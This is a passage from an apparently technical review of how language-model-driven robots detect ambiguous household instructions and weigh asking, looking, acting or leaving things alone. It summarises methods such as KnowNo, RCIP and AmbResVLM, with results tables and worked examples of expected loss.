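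The threshold also makes the robot ask some unnecessary questions. Park and colleagues set it at the 80th percentile of scores for clear commands, so about one clear command in five should exceed it. The ambiguous command "cook something delicious for me" scored 1.22, just under the threshold of 1.24, so the robot reached for the bacon without asking. CLARA can also mistake a missing fact for an ambiguous command. If it can't see an object, it asks the user even when it could look in the next cupboard.

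### Introspective planning: adding explanations

Someone who has handled similar requests before knows which differences matter. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac, 2024) gives a language model a version of this experience. The model first explains, for a set of solved tasks, why the valid options are valid. When a new request arrives, the system retrieves the three most similar examples, and the model uses their explanations to write one for the new request. It then either names the valid options directly or scores the options for conformal prediction, as in KnowNo.

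Liang and colleagues also improved how such systems are scored. Suppose a user asks for a soda and the robot offers a Coke, a Sprite and an apple. KnowNo's measures would count this as a success because the robot asked for help and its list contains the right answer, even though the apple should not be on the list. The table therefore includes how often each method's list contained exactly the valid options. The results are for 200 tasks with GPT-4 Turbo, and the target for the two conformal methods was 85%.

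| Method | Unsure about a clear task | Wrong when sure | Exactly the valid options | List included what the user wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 51.3% | 35.3% | 37.5% | 84.5% |
| Asking outright for the options | 3.8% | 36.2% | 73.5% | 82.5% |
| Introspective, with conformal prediction | 6.4% | 21.6% | 58.0% | 87.5% |
| Introspective, naming options directly | 0.0% | 3.8% | 93.0% | 96.5% |

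The explanations reduced over-asking from 51.3% to 6.4% and kept the guarantee. The direct method, which drops conformal prediction, did better on every measure but has no guarantee. A robot designer may therefore have to choose between better test results and a guarantee that covers new cases of the same kind. The direct method might also do worse in an unfamiliar home, because its stored examples would be less relevant.

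Prompting the model to list the plausible options was the worst method in Ren and colleagues' simulation with PaLM 2. In a test with GPT-4 Turbo, the same method gave exactly the valid options almost twice as often as KnowNo. This suggests that the options a model lists may become more useful as models improve, although the two tests used different tasks.

Introspective planning keeps KnowNo's assumption that exactly one option is correct. But if someone asks for "something to drink", water and juice may both be fine. Liang and colleagues tried a version of conformal prediction that allows several correct options, but it left too many options on the list.

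### AmbiK: the same kitchen task, clear and ambiguous

Most of these tests used scenes with only a few objects. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) has harder tests, with an average of 22.8 objects per kitchen. It contains 1,000 pairs of tasks, and each pair has a clear and an ambiguous version that differ by only a few words. In one pair, the robot is told to pour coffee into "a ceramic mug" in the clear version and "a mug" in the ambiguous one, and the kitchen also has a glass mug. Language models wrote the tasks, and three people checked them.

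Ivanova and colleagues sort the ambiguous versions by which of three types of knowledge resolves them. These types do not correspond to goals, objects and parameters, since answering "which plate?" might require any of the three types of knowledge.

| Type | Share of pairs | Example | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 42% | Which mug to use for coffee | Ask |
| Common sense | 42.5% | What to toast bread in | Use the toaster |
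| Safety | 15.5% | Which plate to heat chicken wings on | Choose a microwave-safe one |

The researchers tested KnowNo and three other methods: LAP, LofreeCP and Binary. LAP also takes into account whether each action is possible and safe. LofreeCP uses conformal prediction but replaces the model's probabilities with measures from repeated sampling. Binary has the model name one action and label it "certain" or "uncertain". The researchers calibrated the methods that needed it on 100 tasks, with a target of 80%. The table shows how often each method was less certain about the ambiguous version of a pair than about the clear one. A conformal method is less certain when it leaves more options open.

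| Model | KnowNo | LAP | LofreeCP | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 27% | 18% | 28% | 4% |
| GPT-4 | 16% | 15% | 20% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 29% | 0% | 3% | 17% |
| Llama-3-8B | 40% | 40% | 44% | 0% |

The ideal score here is about 42%, not 100%, because Ivanova and colleagues want a robot to leave more options open only for the preference tasks. Llama-3-8B scores close to that, but the rates of asking for help show that it does so for the wrong reason.

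| Method and model | Clear | Preference | Common sense | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the robot should do | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| KnowNo, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KnowNo, Llama-3-8B | 52% | 50% | 52% | 52% |
| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 22% | 18% | 27% | 19% |
| LofreeCP, Llama-2-7B | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Binary, all four models | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

KnowNo with Llama-3-8B asked for clarification roughly half the time, whatever the task. If the number of options varies at random, the ambiguous version of an instruction will still have more options than the clear version in many pairs, so a score of 40% doesn't show that the model detected the ambiguity. LofreeCP with GPT-4 asked slightly less often about preference tasks than about clear ones.

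Ivanova and colleagues conclude from these results that a language model's probabilities are likely an inadequate measure of uncertainty. They point out that the GPT models score their first choice far higher than the others, so usually only one option remains. The methods that don't use probabilities also tended to produce options closer to the intended action.

The overall failure is clear, but the evidence that probabilities are to blame is weaker. Calibration is supposed to correct for overconfidence by lowering the cut-off. KnowNo with GPT-4 had a target of 80%, yet even on clear tasks its options contained only 9% of the keywords expected in a right answer. Perhaps the model often failed to write the right option, in which case no way of scoring the options would have helped. The way the methods were evaluated may also be at fault. A method that always acted on a single answer scored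 0% on clear tasks, while Binary, which also produces a single answer, scored 69% with the same model. KnowNo with GPT-4 also never asked for help, so it never had more than one option left, which is hard to reconcile with its 16% in the table of pairs.

When Ivanova and colleagues ran KnowNo with GPT-3.5 on Ren and colleagues' tasks, it succeeded 79% of the time and asked for help 85% of the time, much as in the original study. So the method works on simple scenes like those it was designed for but breaks down in a crowded kitchen. It is uncertain how far this applies now, because GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the two small Llama models are several generations old.

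In a newer study, *CATWAY*, Derner (2026) also questions some of AmbiK's labels. He reused 171 of the preference pairs but dropped 55 others in which the choice was between interchangeable things, such as containers that differ only in material. Derner argues that a sensible assistant would just pick one. When he answered the ambiguous versions of those 55 without seeing the labels, he chose to act on 45, ask about nine and refuse one. The glass and ceramic mugs look like a pair of this kind. A robot that took the nearer mug without asking would fail AmbiK's test, though many people would be happy with either mug.

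### Several evaluators and debates

In surgery, a wrong guess can injure a patient. *LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots* (Davila, Colan and Hasegawa, 2025) applies conformal prediction to the labels "ambiguous" and "clear" instead of to possible actions. The method prompts one language model in five ways. With four of the prompts, the model checks for unclear wording, missing context, an incomplete procedure or a safety risk, and with the fifth it analyses the instruction step by step. Each prompt produces a score from 0 (clear) to 10 (very ambiguous).

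The system compares the average score with those of instructions that people have already labelled. It computes how unusual the new instruction would be in each group:

$$\text{unusualness} = |\text{average score} - \text{group average}| + 0.5 \times \text{variance}$$

The variance is larger when the five evaluators disagree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they give "move it slightly" scores of 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8. The average is 7 and the variance is 0.5. If the average is 6.5 for ambiguous instructions and 2 for clear ones, the unusualness is 0.75 in the ambiguous group and 5.25 in the clear group. The system then counts how many labelled instructions in each group are at least as unusual as the new one. If 11 of 20 ambiguous instructions and none of 20 clear ones are, the two *p-values* are (11 + 1)/21 = 0.57 and (0 + 1)/21 = 0.05. Only the first is above the limit of 0.1, so the system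 labels the instruction ambiguous. If both or neither were above the limit, it would output "uncertain", which can also prompt a question.

The system correctly classified 28 of the 40 test instructions (70%) with Llama 3.2 and 33 (82.5%) with Gemma 3. With either model, it found only three of the five safety-critical ambiguities. These samples are very small. For Llama, the breakdown by type adds up to 12 ambiguous instructions found, but the overall result is 16. Davila and colleagues don't state whether the 40 calibration instructions were different from the 40 test instructions. If they overlapped, the accuracy would look better than it is.

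In *Beyond Single Models* (2025), the same researchers, Davila, Colan and Hasegawa, tested a debate between different models. One model, the leader, reads an instruction and either labels it clear or proposes a question. Two other models, the followers, agree or object, and the leader revises its proposal for up to five rounds. The table shows how often each model recognised an ambiguous instruction alone and as leader.

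| Model | Alone | Leading a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 80.0% | 48.3% |
| Mistral (7B) | 28.3% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 13.3% | 40.0% |

Debate helped the two weak models a great deal but hurt the strong one, Gemma, so Gemma working alone still produced the best result. In the debates, Gemma often started with the right answer and then had to persuade two models that rarely detected ambiguity. The debates also took between 22 and 28 seconds on average, which is a long time for a user to wait.

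The test included only ambiguous instructions, so a robot that asked about everything would have scored 100%. The results therefore don't show how often the debates would have led to unnecessary questions. Some instructions were ambiguous only by the test's definition. For example, the researchers replaced "red" with "crimson" in a scene where the blocks were red, yellow and green, and a model could reasonably classify that instruction as clear.

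### When confidence and clarity come apart

All four signals measure properties of language models, but whether an instruction is ambiguous depends on what people might mean by it. The main objection to using confidence is that a model can have high confidence on an ambiguous instruction and low confidence on a clear one.

| | The model is sure | The model is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| **The instruction is clear** | "Load the plates": it acts, rightly | "Rinse the mandoline", a slicer it doesn't recognise: it asks needlessly |
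| **The instruction is ambiguous** | "Help me with the dishes", when its training examples nearly always show loading: it loads without asking | The same request, with wash and dry about equally likely: it asks, rightly |

Researchers call doubt that comes from the request itself *aleatoric* and doubt that comes from the model's ignorance *epistemic*. One way to separate them is to compare several models, or one model under several prompts, using the entropy measure from ProGAL-VLA:

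$$\text{entropy of the average} = \text{average entropy} + \text{disagreement}$$

Suppose two models each give washing and drying a probability of 0.5. The average is 0.5 for each task and its entropy is 0.69, and all of this uncertainty is within the individual models. If one model instead gives washing a probability of 1 and the other gives drying a probability of 1, the average and its entropy are the same, but all of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the models. The first case suggests an ambiguous request, and the second suggests that at least one model has misinterpreted something. KnowNo uses a single set of probabilities, and CLARA keeps only one answer from each prompt, so neither can make this comparison. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) examines how to estimate the part of a model's uncertainty that ambiguity causes, but it uses questions about text, images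 and databases, not robot tasks.

A robot could also check whether the wording caused its uncertainty by adding the missing information itself. If the model's uncertainty disappears when the robot changes the request to "help me dry the dishes", the wording was the cause. If the uncertainty remains, the model probably lacks information about how to dry dishes or has failed to interpret the scene correctly, and the user's answer wouldn't help much.

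These checks work only when the models' probabilities show some doubt. Suppose both models were trained on data from homes where people load the dishwasher, and each assigns a probability of 0.94 to loading and 0.06 to drying. The models agree and entropy is low, so with a cut-off of 0.25, KnowNo would load the plates without asking. Calibration would correct this if enough of the calibration cases came from homes like hers. Otherwise the robot would need a cut-off of 0.06 or lower for drying to stay on the list of options, and it would then ask about many clear instructions too. Whether the extra questions are worthwhile depends on how much harm the wrong choice would do.

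## What to resolve before acting: ask, look, act or leave alone

To decide whether to ask a question, a robot has to compare the harm a mistake would do with the trouble of avoiding it. If there is a 6% chance that the woman wanted the plates dried, asking is hardly worthwhile, because she can take them out of the dishwasher again. The robot should ask if there is the same chance of handing her the wrong tablets.

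### Comparing expected losses

Let z stand for one possible reading of the request and P(z) for its probability. L(a, z) is the loss if the robot does a when z is the right reading, and c is the cost of asking. The robot should ask when

$$\min_a \sum_z P(z)\,L(a,z) \;>\; \sum_z P(z)\,\min_a L(a,z) \;+\; c$$

The left side is the expected loss of the best action without an answer. The sum on the right is the expected loss with a correct answer, which lets the robot choose the best action for the true reading. The difference between the two sums is the *value of information*, and a question is worth asking if this value exceeds the loss from asking it.

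Suppose that interrupting her is a loss of 1 and that the robot makes no mistake once it has an answer. (All the losses and probabilities for the kitchen are invented.) The robot has a 10% chance of stacking the plates in an order she dislikes, which would be a loss of 2. It also estimates a 10% chance that the pan is cast iron rather than steel. The dishwasher would ruin a cast-iron pan, which would be a loss of 20.

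| Decision | Guess | Ask | Leave alone | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the plates | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 1 | 3 | Guess |
| Pan in the dishwasher | 0.1 × 20 = 2 | 1 | 0.5 | Leave alone |

Asking about the pan is better than guessing, but leaving it in the sink is better still, because she can easily wash it later. Leaving it alone counts as an action, so the left side of the formula is 0.5 and the robot shouldn't ask. If she needed the pan for supper in ten minutes, the penalty for leaving it dirty might be 3, and the robot should ask.

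When guessing and asking are the only choices, the robot should ask if its chance of being wrong is above c/L. This threshold is 50% for the plates and 5% for the pan, so no single confidence threshold suits both. KnowNo's cut-off has this weakness because it depends on how often the robot is allowed to be wrong, not on the consequences of a mistake. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to fixed thresholds in software agents. Their method weighs the expected gain from a question against the effort it requires from the user. It did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives in a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping.

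*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this idea to household plans. Its system satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences without training for the task, while a model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The system also did about 6% better than a version that always asked. Asking fewer questions doesn't have to make plans worse, though the system still missed more than 40% of preferences.

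Other systems leave out part of the comparison. Ghose and colleagues designed a robot that weighs a penalty for interrupting against the entropy of its list of goals. The penalty is highest just after a question and falls steadily to a minimum, which discourages the robot from asking twice in a row. But entropy doesn't measure the harm a mistake would do. If the robot can't tell which of two identical glasses she wants dried first, the entropy is 0.69, though a mistake would do no harm. For the pan, the entropy is only 0.33, but the penalty for a mistake is 20.

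*MIGU* (2026) compares the value of acting with the value of asking one yes-or-no question, but it counts only the reward for success, so it treats breaking a glass as no worse than fetching the wrong spoon. Before comparing, it keeps only the most probable readings, adding them in order until they total at least 90%. For the pan, it would keep "steel" at 90% and drop "cast iron", so the robot would load the pan without counting the 20.

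### When the answer would make no difference

A question has no value if every answer would lead to the same action. Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*, used this in an extension of KnowNo called RCIP:

1. A prediction model scores each intent the person might have, and RCIP keeps those above a cut-off.
2. A planner finds the best action for each remaining intent.
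3. RCIP adds together the scores of intents that lead to the same action.
4. If only one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person what she intends.

For example, when a robot sorts groceries, it may be unclear whether a bin is for "vegetables" or "produce", but a carrot goes in it either way.

The user sets one limit on how often the robot may miss the right action and another on how often it may ask. RCIP then tries many combinations of cut-offs and temperatures on 400 calibration cases and keeps only those that pass a statistical test for both limits. If none pass, the user has to accept more mistakes or more questions.

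Lidard and colleagues tested this in a simulation where a robot car and a human-driven car had to cross a room in opposite directions. There were five hallways, each wide enough for only one car, and the robot didn't know which one the simulated driver had chosen.

| Method | Successful plans | Trials with a request for help |
|---|---|---|
| RCIP | 86% | 27% |
| KnowNo | 87% | 58% |
| Simple Set | 86% | 54% |
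| Never asks | 59% | 0% |

RCIP needed less than half as much help as KnowNo for about the same success. It's unclear how much of this came from grouping intents by action, because RCIP, unlike KnowNo, could also adjust the prediction model's temperature.

Under RCIP's limit on mistakes, a badly stacked plate still counts the same as a ruined pan. A designer could add a separate limit for irreversible damage, but the guarantee would be weak for tasks with several steps. A wrong action can put the robot in a situation unlike any in the calibration cases, so Lidard and colleagues have to add the two limits. With a limit of 15% for wrong actions and 2% for damage, they could guarantee only that damage occurs in at most 17% of tasks.

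Different actions can also produce the same result. Whether a robot dries the left glass or the right glass first, for example, it ends with two dry glasses. A robot would have to compare outcomes to recognise this. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared outcomes for software agents. They removed one or two pieces of information from complete instructions and had agents attempt each shortened version several times.

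| Result of the repeated runs | What it suggests about the missing information |
|---|---|
| Every run fails | *Outcome-critical*: the agent can't succeed without it |
| Some runs succeed, and the end states differ | *Divergent*: success depends on the agent's guess |
| Every run reaches the same successful end state | *Benign*: the agent can work it out |

A fourth category covers instructions that shortening has turned into a different but valid task. If "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", an agent that lists everyone has followed the new instruction. Pu and colleagues removed these cases, leaving 285 shortened instructions for office work, code repair and the use of online tools.

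Letting agents question a simulated user helped, but by very different amounts. On the online-tool tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on all the complete instructions, on 47% of the shortened ones without questions, and on 78% of the shortened ones with questions. On code repair, being able to ask questions raised GPT-5.2's score from 69% to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of attempts and stayed at 79%. These models are no longer current.

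Pu and colleagues also varied how much questions would burden the user by describing that user to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in different ways. The model asked 266 questions when the prompt described someone sitting beside it and waiting to answer, but 124 when the prompt described a busy executive. Access to the user raised its partial-credit score by 25.6 points in the first case and 16.7 in the second. With fewer than half as many questions, the model still got about two-thirds of the benefit, which suggests that it mostly dropped the less useful ones. The researchers leave it to future work to measure the burden and weigh it against the benefit.

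Before acting, a robot could simulate its plan for each interpretation of an instruction and compare the results. If the simulated kitchen ends up looking the same each time, the robot doesn't need to ask which interpretation was meant. But this works only if the simulator models the differences that matter. A simulator that doesn't model rust would show a clean pan whether the pan was steel or cast iron.

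### What looking can settle

The robot can answer some of the remaining questions by looking around the kitchen. Others are about what the woman wants, and it may have to ask her those.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, built this distinction into a robot arm with a camera on its hand. After each view or answer, a vision-language model chooses whether to look again, ask the user or commit to an object. Liu and Yang compared this with three methods that never moved the camera before choosing. "Greedy asking" asks about one likely object at a time, "static asking" offers the user a choice based on the first view, and the third method picks an object without asking.

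They tried each method once in each of nine situations. In five, the arm could see the right object at first but not the detail that identified it, such as the letter on top of a box or the volume number on a book. In two, the user had to say which of three medicines she wanted. In the other two, the medicine she had requested was out of view. The table shows the totals.

| Method | Right object | New views | Questions |
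|---|---|---|---|
| Observe, query or commit | 9 of 9 | 32 | 3 |
| Greedy asking | 7 of 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Static asking | 7 of 9 | 0 | 8 |
| Pick without asking | 2 of 9 | 0 | 0 |

Both asking methods failed only when the medicine was out of view, because no answer about the visible boxes could help. Looking also led to better questions. After reading the labels, the robot could ask about medicines by name, whereas with greedy asking it referred to "the object on the right with a colorful pattern".

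But looking takes effort too. Finding the right volume of a book took 16 of the 32 views, while each asking method settled it with a single question. If each view carried a penalty of 0.1, those 16 would add up to 1.6, more than the penalty for the question. Liu and Yang leave the choice between looking and asking to the model's judgement, with no explicit penalties. In one trial, the model could see that the requested medicine was missing but still asked which of the two visible ones the user wanted. It found the right box only after she repeated her request.

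Each method was tried only once in each situation, so the table shows what each method can do but not how reliably. One of the successes is doubtful. When the robot asked which of the three medicines the user wanted, she said the one for stomach and intestinal problems, which could describe either the digestive tablets or the probiotic ones. Since the wrong medicine could do harm, the robot should arguably have asked again.

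A robot can also take a second look at things it has already recorded. *Remember with Confidence* (Zhang, Gorlo and Carlone, 2026) describes UQ-DAAAM, a system that checks the captions in a robot's stored map of its surroundings. Science X's *Chimney or squirrel?* gives the example of an emergency in which a robot may fail to find a defibrillator because its map mislabels it as a fire extinguisher.

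UQ-DAAAM has a vision-language model describe each object from three views and turns each caption into a list of numbers. It then measures how far the captions spread apart. For two captions with similarity s, both of which the model wrote with full confidence, the score is approximately

$$u = \ln(1 - s^2)$$

A higher score means more disagreement. For example, a similarity of 0.9 gives −1.66, and a similarity of 0.3 gives −0.09. The score also rises when the model gave low probabilities to its own words. If an object's score is above a threshold, UQ-DAAAM selects up to two more recorded frames in which the object is large and near the centre. A language model then merges the captions, giving priority to the new ones.

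With two extra views per object, 92.3% of the uncertain objects fell below the uncertainty threshold. The figure was 34.2% when the extra views went to objects with poor original pictures, and 5.6% when the system chose at random. But these figures measure agreement between captions, not accuracy. The robot's accuracy on descriptive questions about its surroundings rose much less, from 71.1% to 76.1%. In one case, a clearer view led the model to describe a bicycle rack as a phone booth, yet the uncertainty score still fell. Zhang and colleagues warn that several views can all support the same mistake.

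If turning the pan over carries a penalty of 0.2 and shows for certain what it is made of, looking is better than leaving the pan alone, which carries a penalty of 0.5. But if looking only reduces the chance of wrongly loading a cast-iron pan from 10% to 2%, and that mistake carries a penalty of 20, the total is 0.2 + 0.02 × 20 = 0.6, so the robot should leave the pan in the sink.

### What to resolve first

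A robot with several open questions also needs an order, because someone who wanted help won't answer ten of them. The expected-loss comparison suggests this one:

1. **Anything that could cause injury or irreversible damage.** These losses are large, and the robot can't correct the mistake afterwards.
2. **The goal.** It decides which objects and parameters matter at all.
3. **The set of objects.**
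4. **Parameters without a safe default**, meaning a value that does little harm under every open reading.

The robot should settle the goal before the details, because a question about details may turn out to be pointless. Suppose that knowing which rack the user prefers is worth 1.5 if she wants the dishwasher loaded and nothing otherwise. If there is a 50% chance that she wants it loaded, the answer is worth 0.75 on average, too little to justify asking. Once the robot knows she wants the plates loaded, the answer is worth the full 1.5.

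A robot can resolve some ambiguities without asking. Suppose the woman says "help me with the dishes" from the doorway, without gesturing. The robot first considers what damage it could do. It leaves the pan in the sink, plans to grip any glass with 20 newtons of force and moves its arm slowly near her. As in AmbiK's safety cases, it doesn't need to ask before taking these precautions.

The robot next works out the goal. It gives loading the dishwasher a probability of 0.5, washing by hand 0.3 and drying 0.2, and doing the wrong task would mean a loss of 4. Acting on its best guess has an expected loss of 0.5 × 4 = 2, so it asks, and she says "load the dishwasher". The objects are then the three plates in the sink. There may be a 5% chance that she also wants the clean glasses loaded, but leaving them out would mean a loss of only 1, so the expected loss is 0.05.

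Most of the parameters have safe defaults, including the rack and the order of the plates. When to run the machine is less clear. If there is a 40% chance that she wants to wait until night, and starting now would then mean a loss of 3, the expected loss from starting now is 1.2. The loss from leaving the machine off is 0.4, because she can press the button herself. The robot therefore loads the plates, leaves the machine off and tells her so, having asked one question in total.

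The order changes when the task depends on the object. For "discard the milk", the robot has to find out whether the carton is empty before it can choose between the sink and the recycling. A parameter can also need resolving first. Water temperature is a matter of taste within a safe range, but it should be treated as a possible cause of injury if someone is about to put their hands in the sink.

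A robot can sometimes start work before it knows the user's goal, because several possible goals share a first step. Washing dishes by hand and loading the dishwasher both start with scraping leftovers into the bin, and scraping does no harm if the user only wanted the glasses dried. While the robot scrapes, the user might pick up a sponge, and then it would not need to ask.

The same reasoning applies to the wet plate she held out earlier, where drying was the right first step with a probability of 82.5%. If drying it by mistake carries a loss of 2, the expected loss is 0.175 × 2 = 0.35, so the robot should take the plate and dry it. The robot should not put off a question if asking will soon become harder. If she is putting on her coat, asking carries a loss of 1 now but perhaps 5 in ten minutes, when the robot would have to phone her.

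Putting injuries first also avoids a problem with adding up losses. Suppose a designer sets the loss from a scald at 500 and the loss from asking her a question at 1. If the robot estimates the probability of a scald at 0.1%, the expected loss is 0.5, so it would go ahead without asking. Over 1,000 such evenings, it would scald someone about once. A firm limit on water temperature prevents this, however annoying the question is.

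### Where the losses come from

Researchers have often set these losses by hand. *Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback* (Whitney, Rosen and colleagues, 2017) describes an early example, FETCH-POMDP, designed for a robot that hands people things from a table. Like LEGS-POMDP, it plans with part of the situation hidden, in this case the object the person wants. The robot gets 10 points for the right object and loses 12.5 for the wrong one. It loses 6 for pointing at an object and asking "this one?", and 1 for waiting for more words or gestures.

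These numbers imply a confidence threshold. With two candidates and a reliable answer, asking and then choosing correctly earns −6 + 10 = 4 points. If p is the probability that the robot's first guess is right, guessing is better when

$$10p - 12.5(1-p) > 4, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.73$$

In a test with 16 people, the robot chose among two bowls, two markers and two spoons. When identical objects lay close together and the person stood far away, FETCH-POMDP was 11.1% more accurate than a robot that never asked and about a second faster than one that always asked. When the objects were far apart, all three chose correctly more than 97% of the time, but the one that always asked took 3.28 seconds longer.

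Always asking also gave slightly lower average accuracy in the harder layout, though the difference could be due to chance. Whitney and colleagues noticed that the speech recognition sometimes transcribed "yes" as "hand", so each extra question could introduce another mistake. The formula at the start of this section overvalues questions when the robot may mishear, because it assumes a correct answer.

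The researchers started from how many seconds each action took, then adjusted the numbers until the robot was as fast and accurate as possible. The 12.5 was therefore chosen because it worked well, not because it measures how much a wrong spoon would matter to a person. Such settings can change the results considerably. In *Robotic manipulation of multiple objects as a POMDP* (2014), a robot lifted cups to gain information before deciding what to put in a dishwasher, and its performance depended heavily on the reward the researchers chose for lifting a cup or failing to grasp it.

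Setting the harm of each mistake by hand is practical for six objects on a table, but a robot in a home could make thousands of different mistakes. A language model could estimate the harm of each one, and rough estimates would often be enough. If a pan has a 10% chance of being cast iron, the robot should leave it alone rather than load it as long as the harm of ruining it is above 5. An estimate of 6 instead of 20 would lead to the same choice, but with an estimate of 3 the robot would load the pan and risk ruining it.

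The worse problem is that one mistake can make both the probability and the loss wrong. A model that misidentifies cast iron as steel may put the chance of damage at 1% instead of 10%, which lowers the expected loss to 0.2. If it assigns a 100% probability to steel, the expected loss is zero. In either case the robot loads the pan without asking, and the error doesn't show in the calculation.

Fixed rules written by people, such as "never put a pan in the dishwasher unless its label says it is safe", offer some protection. They don't depend on the model's estimate of harm, but they still depend on the model recognising a pan, and they will sometimes be too cautious. The robot can also ask the owner whether the pan can ever go in the dishwasher, instead of asking only about tonight. Leaving the pan causes her an inconvenience of 0.5 every evening, while asking causes an inconvenience of 1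 once. If the robot remembers the answer, asking will have caused less inconvenience than leaving the pan by the third evening.

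## Asking the question, and using answers and corrections

Once a robot has decided that a question is worth the interruption, it must choose the wording. A useful question distinguishes between the remaining interpretations of the instruction, names things the person can see, and is quick to answer.

### Three ways to ask about the dishes

Common sense left six readings of "help me with the dishes": wash the plates, wash the pan, wash both, load the plates, dry the glasses, or put the glasses away. The table shows how many of the six each answer would remove. The averages weight each answer by its probability. For the first average, all six readings are equally likely. For the second, washing the plates has a probability of 80% and the other five readings have 4% each.

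| Question | Readings removed | Average, no favourite | Average, strong favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What do you mean?" | Anything from 0 to 5 | Depends on her reply | Depends on her reply |
| "Shall I wash these or put them away?" | "Wash": 3; "put away": 5; "neither": 4 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| "I'll wash the plates and leave the pan, all right?" | "Yes": 5; "no": 1 | 1.7 | 4.2 |

If the robot asks "What do you mean?", the user may resolve the ambiguity by replying "load the plates, please", but a reply like "the dishes!" doesn't help. The question also doesn't tell her what the robot is unsure about, so she has to work that out herself.

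The second question works best when the robot rates no interpretation as more likely than the others. But the word "these" is also ambiguous, because the things to wash are in the sink and the things to put away are on the rack. The robot would have to point to the things it means or name them.

The third question is better when the robot already has a good guess. She learns from it what is about to happen, as she would from a list of assumptions beside a program. The table probably understates its value, because people who disagree rarely say only "no". If she says "no, do the pan too", she rules out five readings at once.

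Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, choose questions about objects in a similar way. A vision-language model lists the objects that fit a request such as "bring me a drink", with the colour, size, shape, text, material and illustration of each. For every attribute a, the system computes the *information gain*, the expected drop in entropy from asking about it:

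$$IG(a) = H(C) - \sum_v p(v)\,H(C \mid a = v)$$

C is the set of candidates, and p(v) is the share of them with value v for the attribute. Suppose there are four mugs, two red, one blue and one white, and only the white one is small. The entropy starts at 2 bits. Asking about colour leaves 1 bit of entropy half the time and none otherwise, so the average gain is 1.5 bits. Asking about size gains only 0.81 bits on average, so the robot asks about colour.

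Two attributes can split the mugs equally well but differ in how easily people remember them. Terashima and colleagues therefore had 1,200 people look at a picture of an object, close it, and rank the object's attributes by how memorable and useful they were. When two attributes tie on information gain, the robot asks about the one that ranks higher. The system identified the right object 88.5% of the time in a test using a collection of 120 scenes. That figure excludes objects the vision-language model failed to detect, and it covers only the first question. Because the ranking only breaks ties, the robot will still ask about an attribute people hardly notice if it splits the mugs slightly better than colour does.

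Yes-or-no questions are quicker still. *ProCompNav* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested them on requests such as "find the cabinet" in simulated homes with several cabinets. The robot first explores and collects up to five candidates. It then looks for a feature that only some of them have, asks whether the right cabinet has it, and discards the candidates that don't fit the answer. The table shows results on one of three test sets; the ranking by success was the same on the other two.

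| Method | Success | Questions | Length of answers (word pieces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks open questions about each cabinet as it finds it | 10.5% | 1.2 | 109.5 |
| Collects several, then asks open questions about each | 17.5% | 4.1 | 460.2 |
| Collects several, then asks yes-or-no questions | 23.7% | 2.2 | 4.2 |

A model simulated the user and answered open questions with whole paragraphs about wood grain and varnish, so real people's answers would differ less in length. Even with the best method, more than three-quarters of the searches failed. Some failed because the robot ruled out the right cabinet after an answer. For example, if the robot's description of that cabinet leaves out its mirror, the robot rules it out when the user truthfully answers "yes, it has a mirror."

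Participants in a study by Kwon and colleagues preferred yes-or-no questions to open ones. They had a picture of the object on the screen throughout. Someone answering from the next room would have to remember the object, so a ranking of memorable features would help.

### Training models to ask and to use the answer

Chisari, von Hartz and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Task Ambiguity Resolution via Natural Language Interaction*, present AmbResVLM, which handles the whole exchange with one vision-language model:

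1. The model lists the objects that the instruction mentions.
2. It decides whether the instruction is ambiguous in the scene it sees, and explains why.
3. If so, it writes a question.
4. It reads the answer, updates the list and marks each object's position in the image.

The researchers generated 800 instructions for images of a simulated table with blocks and bowls, and 800 for photographs of an office and a kitchen. They used half of each set for training and half for testing.

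AmbResVLM then guided a real robot arm that had learned three tasks from five demonstrations each: putting a cup on a tray, a bowl next to a mug, and bread on a baking tray. The success rate was 97.1%, compared with 69.6% for the best alternative. The table averages the three tasks, with 20 attempts per task in each row.

| Scene | Best alternative | AmbResVLM |
|---|---|---|
| One object of each kind | 97% | 98% |
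| Other things of the same colour | 95% | 98% |
| Several of the same kind, user wants the one from the demonstrations | 77% | 95% |
| Several of the same kind, user wants a different one | 10% | 97% |

The alternative finds objects by comparing the image with the demonstrations, so a user cannot tell it to take the yellow cup instead of the blue one. The last row accounts for nearly four-fifths of the overall gap. Without that row, the scores are 89.4% and 97.2%. The result is good evidence that a robot needs a way to receive the user's choice, but weaker evidence that it can detect when to ask.

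AmbResVLM did poorly on that second point. With photographs, it detected 78% of the ambiguous instructions, but only 48% of the instructions it called ambiguous were. The test set was balanced, so a model that called every instruction ambiguous would have been right about 50% of the time. If exactly half the instructions were ambiguous, AmbResVLM would have asked about roughly 85% of the clear ones. KnowNo did about as badly, even with a correct list of the objects. After getting an answer to its question, AmbResVLM identified the right objects 75% of the time with photographs and 99% of the time in simulation.

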